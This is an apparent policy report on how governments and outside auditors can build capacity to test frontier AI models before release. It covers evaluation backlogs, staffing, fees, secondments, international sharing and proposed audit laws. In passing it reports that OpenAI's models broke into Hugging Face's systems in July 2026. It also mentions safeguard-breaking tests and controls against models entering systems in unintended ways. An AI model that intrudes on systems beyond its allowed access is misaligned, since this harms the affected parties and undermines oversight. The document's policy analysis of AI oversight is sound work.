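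Let S be the average length of an evaluation, u the share of time the team is busy, and T the average time from a model's arrival to its result. A new model has to wait for the models ahead of it and then go through its own evaluation. The average number of models waiting or under test equals the arrival rate multiplied by T, a rule called Little's law. Each of them takes S weeks on average, so the new model waits for S × (arrival rate) × T weeks. Since the arrival rate multiplied by S is u, the wait is simply u × T. Adding the model's own evaluation gives T = uT + S, and therefore:

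T = S / (1 − u)

With S = 3 weeks and u = 0.75, T is 12 weeks. On average, a new model has three others ahead of it, waits nine weeks and then spends three weeks under test.

Executive Order 14409 gives the government a voluntary 30-day window to examine a new model before its developer gives it to other trusted partners. In this example, the chance of finishing an evaluation within t weeks is 1 − e^(−t/T), where T is the average time an evaluation takes, about 12 weeks. The team therefore finishes only about 30 percent of its evaluations within the 30 days (about 4.3 weeks).

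Now suppose the team works twice as fast and needs 1.5 weeks per model. It is busy 37.5 percent of the time, and T falls to 1.5 / 0.625 = 2.4 weeks. The average wait drops from nine weeks to less than one, and about 83 percent of results arrive within 30 days. An evaluator that hires more people may get a second team rather than a faster one, but two teams that each take three weeks and share one queue do almost as well.

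| Evaluator | Share of time busy | Average time to result | Finished within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team, 3 weeks per model | 75% | 12 weeks | 30% |
| Two such teams, one queue | 37.5% | 3.5 weeks | 70% |
| One team, 1.5 weeks per model | 37.5% | 2.4 weeks | 83% |

The delays come from irregular timing. If a model arrived exactly every four weeks and every evaluation took exactly three, no model would wait and every result would meet the deadline. If every evaluation took exactly three weeks but models still arrived at random, the average time to a result would fall from 12 weeks to 7.5, but only about 34 percent of evaluations would finish within 30 days.

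Model releases tend to come in bursts. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, 2026, was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). NIST planned to report on the same number of models in all of fiscal 2027 if it got no extra money.

At that pace, a team that takes three weeks per model would finish two or three evaluations in the seven weeks, and its backlog would grow for as long as the burst lasted. Even the faster team would be busy about 86 percent of the time. If Google kept up the pace, the faster team's results would take more than ten weeks on average, even if it tested nothing from OpenAI or Anthropic. The US center also tests Chinese models, which add to its load.

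These calculations overstate the problem in some ways. Models released close together may be versions of one another, so an evaluator can reuse much of its work or test only the most capable one. Developers can also warn evaluators that a model is coming. A real evaluator does not let models queue for 12 weeks, because they would be released long before their turn. It shortens the tests, skips some models or reports after release. An overloaded programme may therefore have less thorough results and untested models but no visible backlog.

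### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office has few staff to use its legal powers. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that the unit responsible for evaluating the most advanced models had 36 people in July 2026. They cover four large-scale risks: biological attacks, loss of control over a model, hacking and mass manipulation.

The European Commission's own count is slightly higher. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the Commission told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, out of more than 140 in the whole office. On either count, the unit has fewer than half as many people as UK AISI has technical staff. The rest of the office includes lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrators, so its total size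 is a poor guide to how many models it could test.

Recruitment has been slow. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives an earlier total of more than 125 staff and a plan to recruit another 35 by the end of that year. Given the later figure of just over 140, the office seems to have missed this target or lost some staff while hiring others. In May 2026 five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission that the office's resources were not keeping pace with its tasks. Christoph cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, about four times as many as the present safety unit has. Christoph also notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models.

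The office and its outside evaluators also had trouble getting access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, in the months before the office's powers took effect on August 2, 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said access would become mandatory "where necessary" from August. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the office has nevertheless said it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", meaning discussions with the developer, and to use its formal powers if these fail. Discussions suit a small staff because they take less work than a formal investigation, but they also give the developer time to release its next model.

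The European Union's first well-documented access to a new model after August 2 was ENISA's delayed testing of Mythos 5. That access came from negotiations with Anthropic, not from the office's enforcement powers. ENISA supports the Commission's work on cybersecurity, but its tests cannot replace an evaluation of biological risk or loss of control.

Until European evaluators can test a model themselves, they have to rely mainly on what its developer tells them. The AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce large-scale risks, so the office can at least demand their documents, but the companies run the tests and write the reports. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that lawmakers "learned of it from a corporate blog".

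### Governments with an institute but no access

Several other governments have founded institutes but still cannot test the most important new models. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and kept it from the public because of its hacking abilities. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The New York Times. Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan and Singapore have similar institutes but did not receive it.

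Australia's case shows how a lack of money and a lack of access can reinforce each other. Its institute will receive 30 million Australian dollars over four years, about a sixteenth of British funding. *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an opinion article in Pearls and Irritations, argues that Britain gets early access because its institute is well funded, and that Australia's probably could not have contributed much even if Anthropic had offered it the model. A developer has little reason to share an unreleased model with an evaluator that cannot tell it anything new, but without access to such models an evaluator struggles to build the skills that would make it useful.

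Money is only part of the explanation. The US center gets early access on a small budget, probably because it belongs to the developers' home government. UK AISI also had an early start, growing out of a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A government that triples its institute's budget now would not gain either advantage.

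For Mythos Preview, Anthropic's own testing and UK AISI's evaluation partly filled the gap. UK AISI published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. Other governments could therefore learn from an independent evaluator roughly how good the model was at hacking, but they could not choose the tests or ask how the model would perform against software that their own hospitals and banks use.

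A government that sees only the developer's own test results can probably form a fair idea of what a model can do, but it may well overestimate how hard the model is to misuse. The developer knows its model best and has more computing power than any government evaluator, and OpenAI's measurements of hacking skill agreed closely with UK AISI's. However, UK AISI quickly broke safeguards that companies had already tested themselves.

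Open-weight models are an exception to the problem of access, because once the developer publishes the weights, an institute in Canberra or Tokyo can download and test the model without anyone's permission. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled one such model, Kimi K3, which developers ranked above GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 in a blind comparison of coding ability, according to The Next Web. The institute still needs the hardware to run it. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, fill 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each, far more than a single AI chip holds. The institute also cannot start until the weights are public, and by then anyone else with enough hardware can use the model too.

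## How can governments build the capacity to evaluate?

Governments can hire more specialists, charge developers a fee, borrow the developers' staff and computers, or share the work with other countries. Britain has shown that a government can recruit AI researchers quickly if it relaxes its usual rules on pay and hiring. Fees could fund a much larger programme, but they would make the evaluator depend financially on the companies it tests, and in the United States they would require a new law.

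### Pay and hiring rules

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) raises pay by adding a "technical allowance" to each base salary. Its recruitment notice, *Expression of Interest*, lists a base salary of £74,605 and an allowance of £70,395 at the top level, for a total of £145,000. At the lowest advertised level, the base is £39,850 and the allowance is at least £25,150. The institute pays pension contributions only on the base, so a pound of allowance costs it less than a pound of base salary.

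UK AISI also needed to hire faster. In the AI industry, a recruit normally starts work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The British civil service normally has to fill posts through open competition, but the Commission, which regulates its hiring, can grant exceptions. After the institute approached it in 2024, the Commission tried "class approvals", which let the institute fill a small number of posts of an agreed type without a full competition.

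Hiring without open competition makes it easier for managers to favour people they know. The Commission therefore required several technical and behavioural interviews for each post and regular reports on how the institute used the approvals. It also publishes the exceptions it grants for senior posts. The Commission was satisfied enough to raise the institute's allowance and offer the scheme to other organizations. The exceptions last for fixed periods, so the institute may have to keep replacing people.

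The American center has a similar shortcut called "direct-hire authority", which lets an agency fill jobs with a severe shortage of candidates without rating and ranking the applicants. NIST has used it to advertise a technical post on the center's Frontier Assessment team, with an appointment that it can extend up to four years.

Low pay is a common explanation for the center's small size. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a March 2026 brief by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood, puts the 2025 limit on ordinary federal salaries at $195,200. Bonuses can raise the total to $250,600. The brief, published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, compares this with median pay of more than $500,000 for software engineers in the AI industry. But the ordinary federal limit is almost exactly what UK AISI pays at its top level, so pay limits alone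 cannot explain why the British institute is so much larger.

Funding for staff is probably the tighter limit. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* page, updated on September 30, 2026, lists six teams, none of which is hiring. IFP estimates that each technical employee costs the government about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, the center's $10 million appropriation would pay for 28 people, with nothing left for computing power or outside contracts. IFP estimates that a minimal center would cost $26 million a year, and one that could do all the work the administration has assigned to it would cost $84 million.

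The center also hires only US citizens, while UK AISI says it may be able to hire people of any nationality. The American rule probably simplifies classified work, but it excludes many of the world's AI researchers.

Several proposals would loosen the pay rules. Salvador and colleagues want Congress to let agencies hire up to 20 "Highly Qualified AI Experts" outside the normal procedures and pay ranges, as the Pentagon already can for other specialists. A Senate bill would extend through 2035 NIST's power to hire critical technical experts, according to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

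Another bill would let the Commerce Department's export-control bureau hire up to 25 outside experts for up to five years and pay them as much as the Vice President. congress.wiki's *BIS STRENGTH Act* (2026) lists two objections: career staff may resent colleagues who earn far more, and an administration could use the power to bring in political appointees. Political appointments would be especially damaging at an evaluator, because developers and the public need to trust that its results do not depend on who is in office.

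### Secondments and conflicts of interest

Governments can bring in experts by secondment, the loan of an employee from one organization to another for a fixed time. At the July 2026 hearing, Kratsios said he wanted an organization that could recruit talented people for "tours of duty", FedScoop reports. A federal programme already lets agencies borrow staff from universities, nonprofits and government-funded research centers, and share the cost with the lender. It does not cover companies, where most frontier AI experts work. The Pentagon has a separate exchange for the private sector. Salvador and colleagues propose extending it to AI posts across the government and creating a reserve of technical experts who would work for the government up to 130 days a year while keeping their private jobs.

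An engineer on loan from a developer might have to test that company's next model, or might see a rival's unreleased model and a list of its weaknesses. The evaluating body can keep the engineer away from both kinds of work, but only five companies have agreements with the American center and all of them compete, so the engineer would have little left to do. Academics and staff of independent nonprofits are easier to place, although some also have research grants or consulting work from developers.

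People who leave a developer permanently may still own its shares, which can be worth many times a government salary. Federal rules make recruits sell most of these holdings, which Salvador and colleagues see as an obstacle to hiring. The rules deter people, but they are also the main protection against a tester who would lose money by reporting a serious flaw. NIST's job notice requires recruits to disclose their finances within 30 days of starting and every year after.

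Ties to a developer can also become a political problem. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of the center. Transformer links the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

IFP regards borrowing staff from other agencies and universities as a stopgap that could not staff even its minimal center. Borrowing works better for filling a specific gap, such as the need for a virologist during one round of biological tests, than for permanent work like building new test suites.

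### What drug companies' fees did for drug review

The closest precedent for charging developers comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it in the United States. In the early 1990s the agency had too few reviewers, some of them without computers, and American patients waited for drugs that were already on sale in Europe. The industry had opposed every earlier proposal for fees, but it cooperated on the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, under which companies would pay fees and the FDA would commit to review deadlines.

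FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)*, a 2005 paper, describes the fees that drug companies paid at the time. They paid for each application, and annually for each factory and each product on the market. Each type of fee brought in about a third of the revenue. The application fee was $767,400 in fiscal 2006, and companies paid it when they applied, so it did not depend on the decision. To ensure that the fees added to public funding, the FDA could collect them only if it also spent a minimum amount of its appropriation on drug review.

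Staff numbers rose and approval times fell:

| Measure | Start | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug review staff (full-time equivalents) | 1,277 (1992) | 2,503 (2004) | FDA |
| Median approval time, standard drugs | 27 months (1993) | 14 months (2001) | GAO |
| Median approval time, priority drugs | 21 months (1993) | 6 months (2001) | GAO |
| Standard drugs and biological products | 22.1 months (1993) | 13.8 months (2003) | FDA |
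| Priority drugs and biological products | 13.2 months (1993) | 6.4 months (2003) | FDA |

The GAO figures come from *Food and Drug Administration* (2002), a study by Congress's audit office. Both sets of figures start in 1993, when the FDA first collected fees, so they do not compare approval times before and after the law. Cantor's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992* (1997) made that comparison and found that review and approval took a third less time after 1993 than before the law.

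The deadlines had side effects. They applied to the FDA's review, not its final decision, so the agency could meet a deadline by sending the company a list of problems, which started another round of review. GAO found that the share of standard applications approved in the first round fell from 54 percent in 1998 to 37 percent in 2001. Some reviewers skipped training to keep up, and turnover was high.

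Between 1992 and 2000, FDA staff outside drug review fell from 7,736 to 6,571, partly because the agency had to protect its spending on drug review to keep the fees. An AI evaluator that collects fees only for testing new American models might similarly neglect Chinese models or delay retesting models after a repair.

### Did the fees make the regulator too friendly?

The evidence from drug withdrawals is weak. GAO found that companies withdrew 1.56 percent of the drugs approved from 1993 to 1996 for safety reasons, and 5.34 percent of those approved from 1997 to 2000. But the rate rose only from 3.10 percent for the eight years before the law to 3.47 percent for the eight years after it. The FDA objected that four-year periods had too few withdrawals to show a trend. Some of the withdrawn drugs had side effects too rare for trials to detect, and others became dangerous because doctors and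 patients used them incorrectly.

There is better evidence that the industry gained influence over the agency's priorities. Industry fees paid for 7 percent of drug review in fiscal 1993 and nearly half in 2001. By fiscal 2025 they provided more than 70 percent of the FDA's whole budget for human drugs, according to *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021*. The law expires every five years, and the agency and the industry negotiate the terms of each renewal in private. Since 2003 the FDA has held parallel meetings with patients and other members of the public, but these groups do not take part in the negotiations.

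*Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* cites research by Mitchell and colleagues suggesting that these negotiations helped expand faster routes to approval and lower the standard of evidence. The companies can also win concessions that have little to do with drug review. In the 2026 talks, the FDA proposed a $10 million penalty for companies that run their first human trials abroad. BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) reports that the industry appeared to have replaced the penalty with a $2 million discount for trials in the United States.

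Individual reviewers may have their own reasons to please the industry. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a study which found that 15 of 55 FDA reviewers of cancer and blood-disease drugs later worked or consulted for drug companies. Reviewers could take such work even if companies paid the agency no fees. In the FDA's defence, it keeps fee collection separate from review and says reviewers generally do not know whether a company has paid.

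The evidence suggests that fees gave companies a say in how fast the FDA works and what it works on, but it does not show that companies bought approval for particular drugs. *Assessing Impacts of PDUFA on FDA Drug Approval Times* notes that the benefits and drawbacks of faster review are difficult to measure, so it is hard to say whether the extra speed did more good than harm.

### Would fees work for a handful of AI developers?

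AI developers could easily afford a fee. If the five companies with American testing agreements split the cost of IFP's $84 million center equally, each would pay about $17 million a year. The FRONTIER Act, a bill outlined in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, defines a "very large" developer as one that has spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, among other conditions. A company that spent that minimum would pay about half a percent of its average annual development spending.

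AI developers have less reason to pay a fee than drug companies did. A drug company cannot sell its product until the FDA approves it, so a faster review is worth a great deal to it. An American AI developer needs no such approval and could avoid a fee on voluntary testing by not volunteering, so Congress would have to make the fee compulsory.

Fee funding is also vulnerable when only a few companies pay. The FDA expected about 129 full application fees in fiscal 2006, so it could afford to lose a few. Even so, fewer applications than expected had left it $57 million short of its estimates between 1998 and 2002. An AI evaluator with five equal payers would lose a fifth of its fee income if one company stopped paying during a legal dispute. Its testers would also know that every company they tested was paying fees to the evaluator.

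A compulsory levy based on each company's spending on AI development, rather than the number of models it submits, would avoid some of these problems. The evaluator would then have no financial reason to attract more tests or please a particular company. It could also save surplus income for a bad year, as some American agencies do, according to ACUS (2023), a federal body that studies how agencies work. Congress should set the evaluator's goals itself, because private negotiations with five companies would give each of them even more influence than drug companies have over the FDA.

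In the United States, the proposed FRONTIER Act would instead make very large developers hire licensed private assessors. Another bill, the EPIC Act, would create a foundation to collect money from companies and charities for NIST's work, including fellowships and partnerships. IFP supports the bill as an addition to public funding. The foundation could raise money without a compulsory levy, but donors could stop giving after an unwelcome evaluation result.

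### Staff and computing power from developers

On June 30, 2026, the day the US government lifted export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic promised government testers support beyond access to its models. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company said its technical staff would work alongside the evaluators during testing before release. It also promised dedicated teams for joint research, a "significant compute allocation" and test tools that the government could use on other companies' models.

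This kind of help costs the government little and can arrive quickly. Anthropic's engineers already know how to get the most out of its models, which an outside team might need weeks to learn. But the company did not say how much computing power or staff it would provide, or for how long, and nothing in the announcement would stop it from withdrawing the offer.

Free computing power may also save less than it seems to. For its larger center, IFP budgets 8 percent of staff and overhead costs for computing, or roughly $6 million of the $84 million. Skilled staff cost more, and an evaluator that relies on a developer's experts may not build its own expertise.

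Developer staff who sit beside the testers can also see what they are testing. UK AISI asks companies not to log its tests because logs could reveal the same information. If a company learns the questions, it can train a model to do well on them or block those attacks without fixing the underlying weakness. A company that donates tests could also choose tasks that suit its own models better than a rival's. An evaluator can reduce these risks by choosing and scoring the tests itself, and by using developer staff only to set up the model and fix technical faults.

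### Testing without exposing secrets

Both sides in an evaluation have secrets. The developer does not want anyone to copy the model's weights, and the evaluator may have test questions about weapons that it cannot show a company. If the test runs on the developer's computers, the developer may see the questions. If it runs on the government's computers, the government needs the weights and has to protect them from theft.

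On March 27, 2026, the American center announced an agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds open-source software for this problem. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes joint research on ways to test AI systems while keeping the model, the data or the test confidential. ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* explains that the work will use OpenMined's PySyft software, which lets researchers analyse private data without seeing it or getting a copy.

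To test a frontier model this way, the developer and the evaluator might first agree on the test program and on what it may report. The developer would then load the encrypted model, and the evaluator the encrypted questions, onto a protected computer that neither can inspect while it is running. The program would put the questions to the model, score the answers and release only the agreed result, such as the percentage correct.

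This would suit automated tests with clear answers, but it would be less useful for manual attacks on safeguards, or for a biologist who needs to judge a long answer in full. If only a score is available, a faulty test can also go unnoticed, because nobody can read the answers to see why the model failed. NIST announced a research project but gave no cost or date for a working system, so it is too early to rely on these tools for the hardest evaluations.

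### Sharing the work between countries

The American and British institutes have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and model testing. In late 2024 they ran separate but complementary tests on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1 before their release. Both institutes later tried to break the safeguards of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as well. In these cases the benefit came from having two teams look for different weaknesses, and neither institute saved much work by relying on the other's results.

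A wider network of government institutes has concentrated on methods. Its members met with companies and technical groups in San Diego in December 2025 to discuss good practice for automated tests, and reached a preliminary consensus, according to NIST (2026). Common methods make it easier for one country to use another's findings, but they do not give members access to unreleased models.

Sharing software is the cheapest way for governments to pool evaluation capacity. UK AISI publishes Inspect, its program for running AI tests, as open source, so a new institute does not have to build its own. Test questions are harder to share because some are classified or would help a criminal, and developers may accidentally train their models on public questions and make the scores meaningless.

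National restrictions can stop joint work. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employed, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Such an order covers British government testers, whatever agreements their institute has signed. When the US government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 later that month, a set of American organizations regained access first, while Anthropic was still discussing access for its international partners.

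The governments also want different things from testing. NIST says the American center's duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The EU AI Office can use test results to enforce the law. American officials may therefore hesitate to give European colleagues a finding that could lead to a fine for an American company.

The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would make it part of the center's job to share good practice with allies and coordinate with them on building test environments, but it does not guarantee allies access to American models.

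### Which remedies work soonest?

Developers' staff and computing power can help within months, because the companies already have both. Shared software is available now. Secondments and direct hires can also add people within months if the evaluator can fund the posts. Even one more team can shorten delays sharply, as in the earlier queue example.

Building a large permanent staff takes years. The first five-year drug-fee programme paid for nearly 600 new reviewers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*, and the FDA needed 12 years to roughly double its review staff. When the programme started, the FDA already had more than 1,200 reviewers and the power to keep a drug off the market. An AI levy would start with a team of perhaps 30 people and no such power, and Congress would first have to pass a law to create it.

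## Can outside auditors do what government evaluators cannot?

Outside assessors can add testing capacity faster than a government can hire, and some can keep working when a public budget shrinks. But they have no more power than the American and British evaluators to make a developer share a model or fix a flaw. Under the main auditing schemes of 2026, auditors mostly check a company's safety procedures, which is a narrower task than testing each new model.

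Testing a model and auditing a company are different jobs. A compliance auditor reads the company's safety plan, asks for records and interviews staff to see whether the company did what it promised. If the plan calls for a biology test before each launch, the auditor can confirm that the company ran one, but may not know whether the test was hard enough to reveal a dangerous ability.

### Nonprofits, commercial auditors and federal research centers

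METR, the main example of a nonprofit assessor, relies on donations, so it has no sales to lose by publishing a critical report. But it needs developers to invite it to see their next models, which gives it some reason to stay on good terms with them.

Commercial assessors sell their services, often to the developer whose model they examine. They include small testing firms such as Trajectory Labs. Apollo Research joined this group when it became a for-profit company. A contract can give such a firm good access, but the client can decline to renew the contract.

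Under contract to US government agencies, universities, nonprofits and companies run federally funded research and development centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the centers' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. They also have secure facilities and technical staff who already work with the defence agencies.

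| | Nonprofits | Commercial auditors | Federal research centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to unreleased models | Developer's invitation | Contract with the developer | Through a government programme or a developer's consent |
| Who pays | Mostly donors | Usually the developer | Federal agencies |
| Main pressure on independence | Fear of losing access | Fear of losing the client | Fear of losing federal contracts |
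| Classified work | Only with government clearance | Only with government clearance | Secure facilities already in place |

Supporters of private assessment expect it to bring in skills that governments lack. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that specialist firms have more expertise and capacity than the Commerce Department, and that competition would give them a reason to improve. Private firms can pay more than a government agency, but they recruit from the same small group of experts. A firm that hires a government tester by doubling their salary may therefore reduce the government's capacity while adding to its own.

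### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI). Each company agreed to set up internal controls on its models, a team to check them, and a board committee to oversee the results. Each also agreed to work with an external auditor or evaluator.

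The auditor's task under the accord is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The controls should cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter computer systems in unintended ways. They apply during training and deployment, so an auditor could examine a model before its release. Attacking a safeguard, as UK AISI does, is a good way to check it, but the accord requires neither an attack nor any test before launch. It also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so a company could probably meet its commitment by reviewing documents.

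The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding" (Eastland, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). He also praised the companies for their "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord's text leaves open the possibility of making the commitments law later.

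On December 3, the six companies agreed to their first deadlines. They must hire their auditors by December 31 and have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company has to meet the standards the auditor will check. The companies will also "aim to" have their board committees meet by the end of January. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

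### Illinois SB 315

From January 1, 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York have similar safety laws but require no independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations (Cooley, 2026). Cooley compares the audit requirement to the outside audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires for online content.

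The auditor examines the developer's conduct. The law requires "an independent audit of compliance" with its section on safety frameworks, as quoted by DLA Piper (2026). These frameworks are published plans in which developers explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls and have technical expertise in frontier AI safety. The developer must hand over the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, according to Wilson Sonsini.

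Such an audit could expose a company that promised a test and skipped it, but a company that promises little would pass more easily. Annual audits are also slow compared with the pace of releases. Google released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026. At that pace, an annual audit would cover dozens of models, most of them already in public use.

A New York State Assembly bill takes a similar approach. It defines a third-party verifier as someone a developer engages to check whether the developer complies with its own framework.

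### Licensed verification organizations

The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 would have an auditor judge whether a developer's safety plan is good enough and whether the developer follows it. Obernolte and Trahan would have the US center license private "independent verification organizations" to do this work. An applicant would submit its proposed tests and methods, show that it is independent of the AI industry, and convince the center's director that its plan is adequate.

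A licensed verifier would examine each large developer twice a year and could ask for unredacted records and access to staff and systems. If new information undermined an earlier finding, the verifier would have seven days to tell the center, and the developer would have another seven to respond. The center could order an extra audit after a serious incident or a substantial change to a model.

The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in certain ways such as helping to make a biological weapon. The verifier would judge whether a developer has reduced this risk enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh what remains, given the likelihood and size of each. A more useful model could therefore carry more risk and still pass. The verifier would also have to estimate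 a model's benefits, which takes very different skills from breaking its safeguards.

Verifiers might test models as part of this work, but no launch would have to wait for their report. The draft would encourage earlier outside testing by requiring developers to explain in their safety plans how they use third parties to assess risks and safeguards, and to state in their public report on each new model how far a third party took part. But it sets no minimum amount of testing or access. Transformer notes that developers would not have to follow their auditors' recommendations either.

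According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the sponsors later split the draft into separate bills and moved the verification scheme into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23. The bill was still pending in late November. It requires an annual compliance audit for large developers, and continuous assessment by a licensed verifier only for the very largest. It also transfers the licensing power from the center to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

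Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, according to Rep. Trahan's office. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. An ordinary weakness, such as a jailbreak that the developer has not fixed, would probably not qualify as an imminent catastrophic risk.

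The bill might also prevent the Illinois audits from starting. Its July version bars states from imposing new audit duties for catastrophic AI risks, and the sponsors' summary lists SB 315 as a target. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a November 19 summary from Trahan's office would leave more protective state laws in place.

### The proposal to use federal research centers

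In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed a role for outside assessors in the government's classified tests. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps set the classified threshold of hacking ability that makes a model a "covered frontier model", then decides which models meet it. The Federation objects that the same official does both, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. If the threshold is too high, a dangerous model could avoid early government review, and the public would have no way to discover the error.

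The Federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centers as third-party assessors. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal is based on FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud computing services, in which an assessor examines a service and government officials decide whether to authorize it.

This proposal comes closest to outside testing before release, because the order asks developers to share covered models with the government before giving them even to trusted partners. It also solves the secrecy problem that would keep most nonprofits and commercial firms out of this work. But it would cover only hacking. The Federation concedes that another assessor would take extra time and money, but considers the cost manageable because the centers already have contracts, staff and secure premises. The time may be harder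 to find, since the order gives the government at most 30 days with a model.

The centers would be independent of AI companies but less independent of the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. The department would appoint the assessors and already pays for much of their work, so a center might hesitate to tell a major customer that its threshold is wrong. The proposal would be stronger if a different department chose the assessors, or if the assessors also reported to Congress.

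### Can an auditor be honest about the company that pays it?

The main objection to private auditing is that an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Under the accord, the Illinois law and both federal bills, the developer hires its own auditor. Illinois bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has a similar rule for its compliance audits but allows the developer to pay for them. These rules stop an auditor from owning shares in its client, but an auditor that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

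Some of the best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with factories that had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Under the usual system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Auditors in this group were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories reduced their pollution.

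The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much random assignment would achieve alone, but random assignment would probably help. Suppose there are five licensed auditors, and each has an 80 percent chance of rejecting a weak safety plan. If a regulator picks one at random, the plan passes 20 percent of the time. If the developer can instead ask all five for a preliminary opinion and hire the one that likes the plan best, the plan fails only if all five would reject it. If their judgments are independent, the chance of that is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so the plan passes about 67 percent of the time, even though every auditor is honest.

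Random assignment works less well if only two or three firms can do the audits. Some may also lack expertise in the risk that matters most for a particular model. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, warns that a shortage of assessors could keep new companies out of the market.

Pooled payment is easier to arrange. Developers would pay into a common fund, from which a public body would pay each auditor a fixed fee. If developers also could not choose their auditors, an auditor would have no reason to fear losing a client over a harsh report. The industry would still supply the money and, as with drug-review fees, might gain influence over what auditors look for.

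Licensing works by threatening an auditor's business. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would lose its license if models it had verified failed to reduce catastrophic risk enough. It could keep the license by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. This gives a verifier a good reason to document the problems it finds. However, the threat depends on someone discovering the failure, and a weak safeguard may go unnoticed for years if no criminal exploits it.

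The earlier draft would also have protected licensed verifiers from most lawsuits over a catastrophe. An injured person could sue only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence. This protection might persuade more firms to enter a risky business, but it would weaken verifiers' incentive to be careful.

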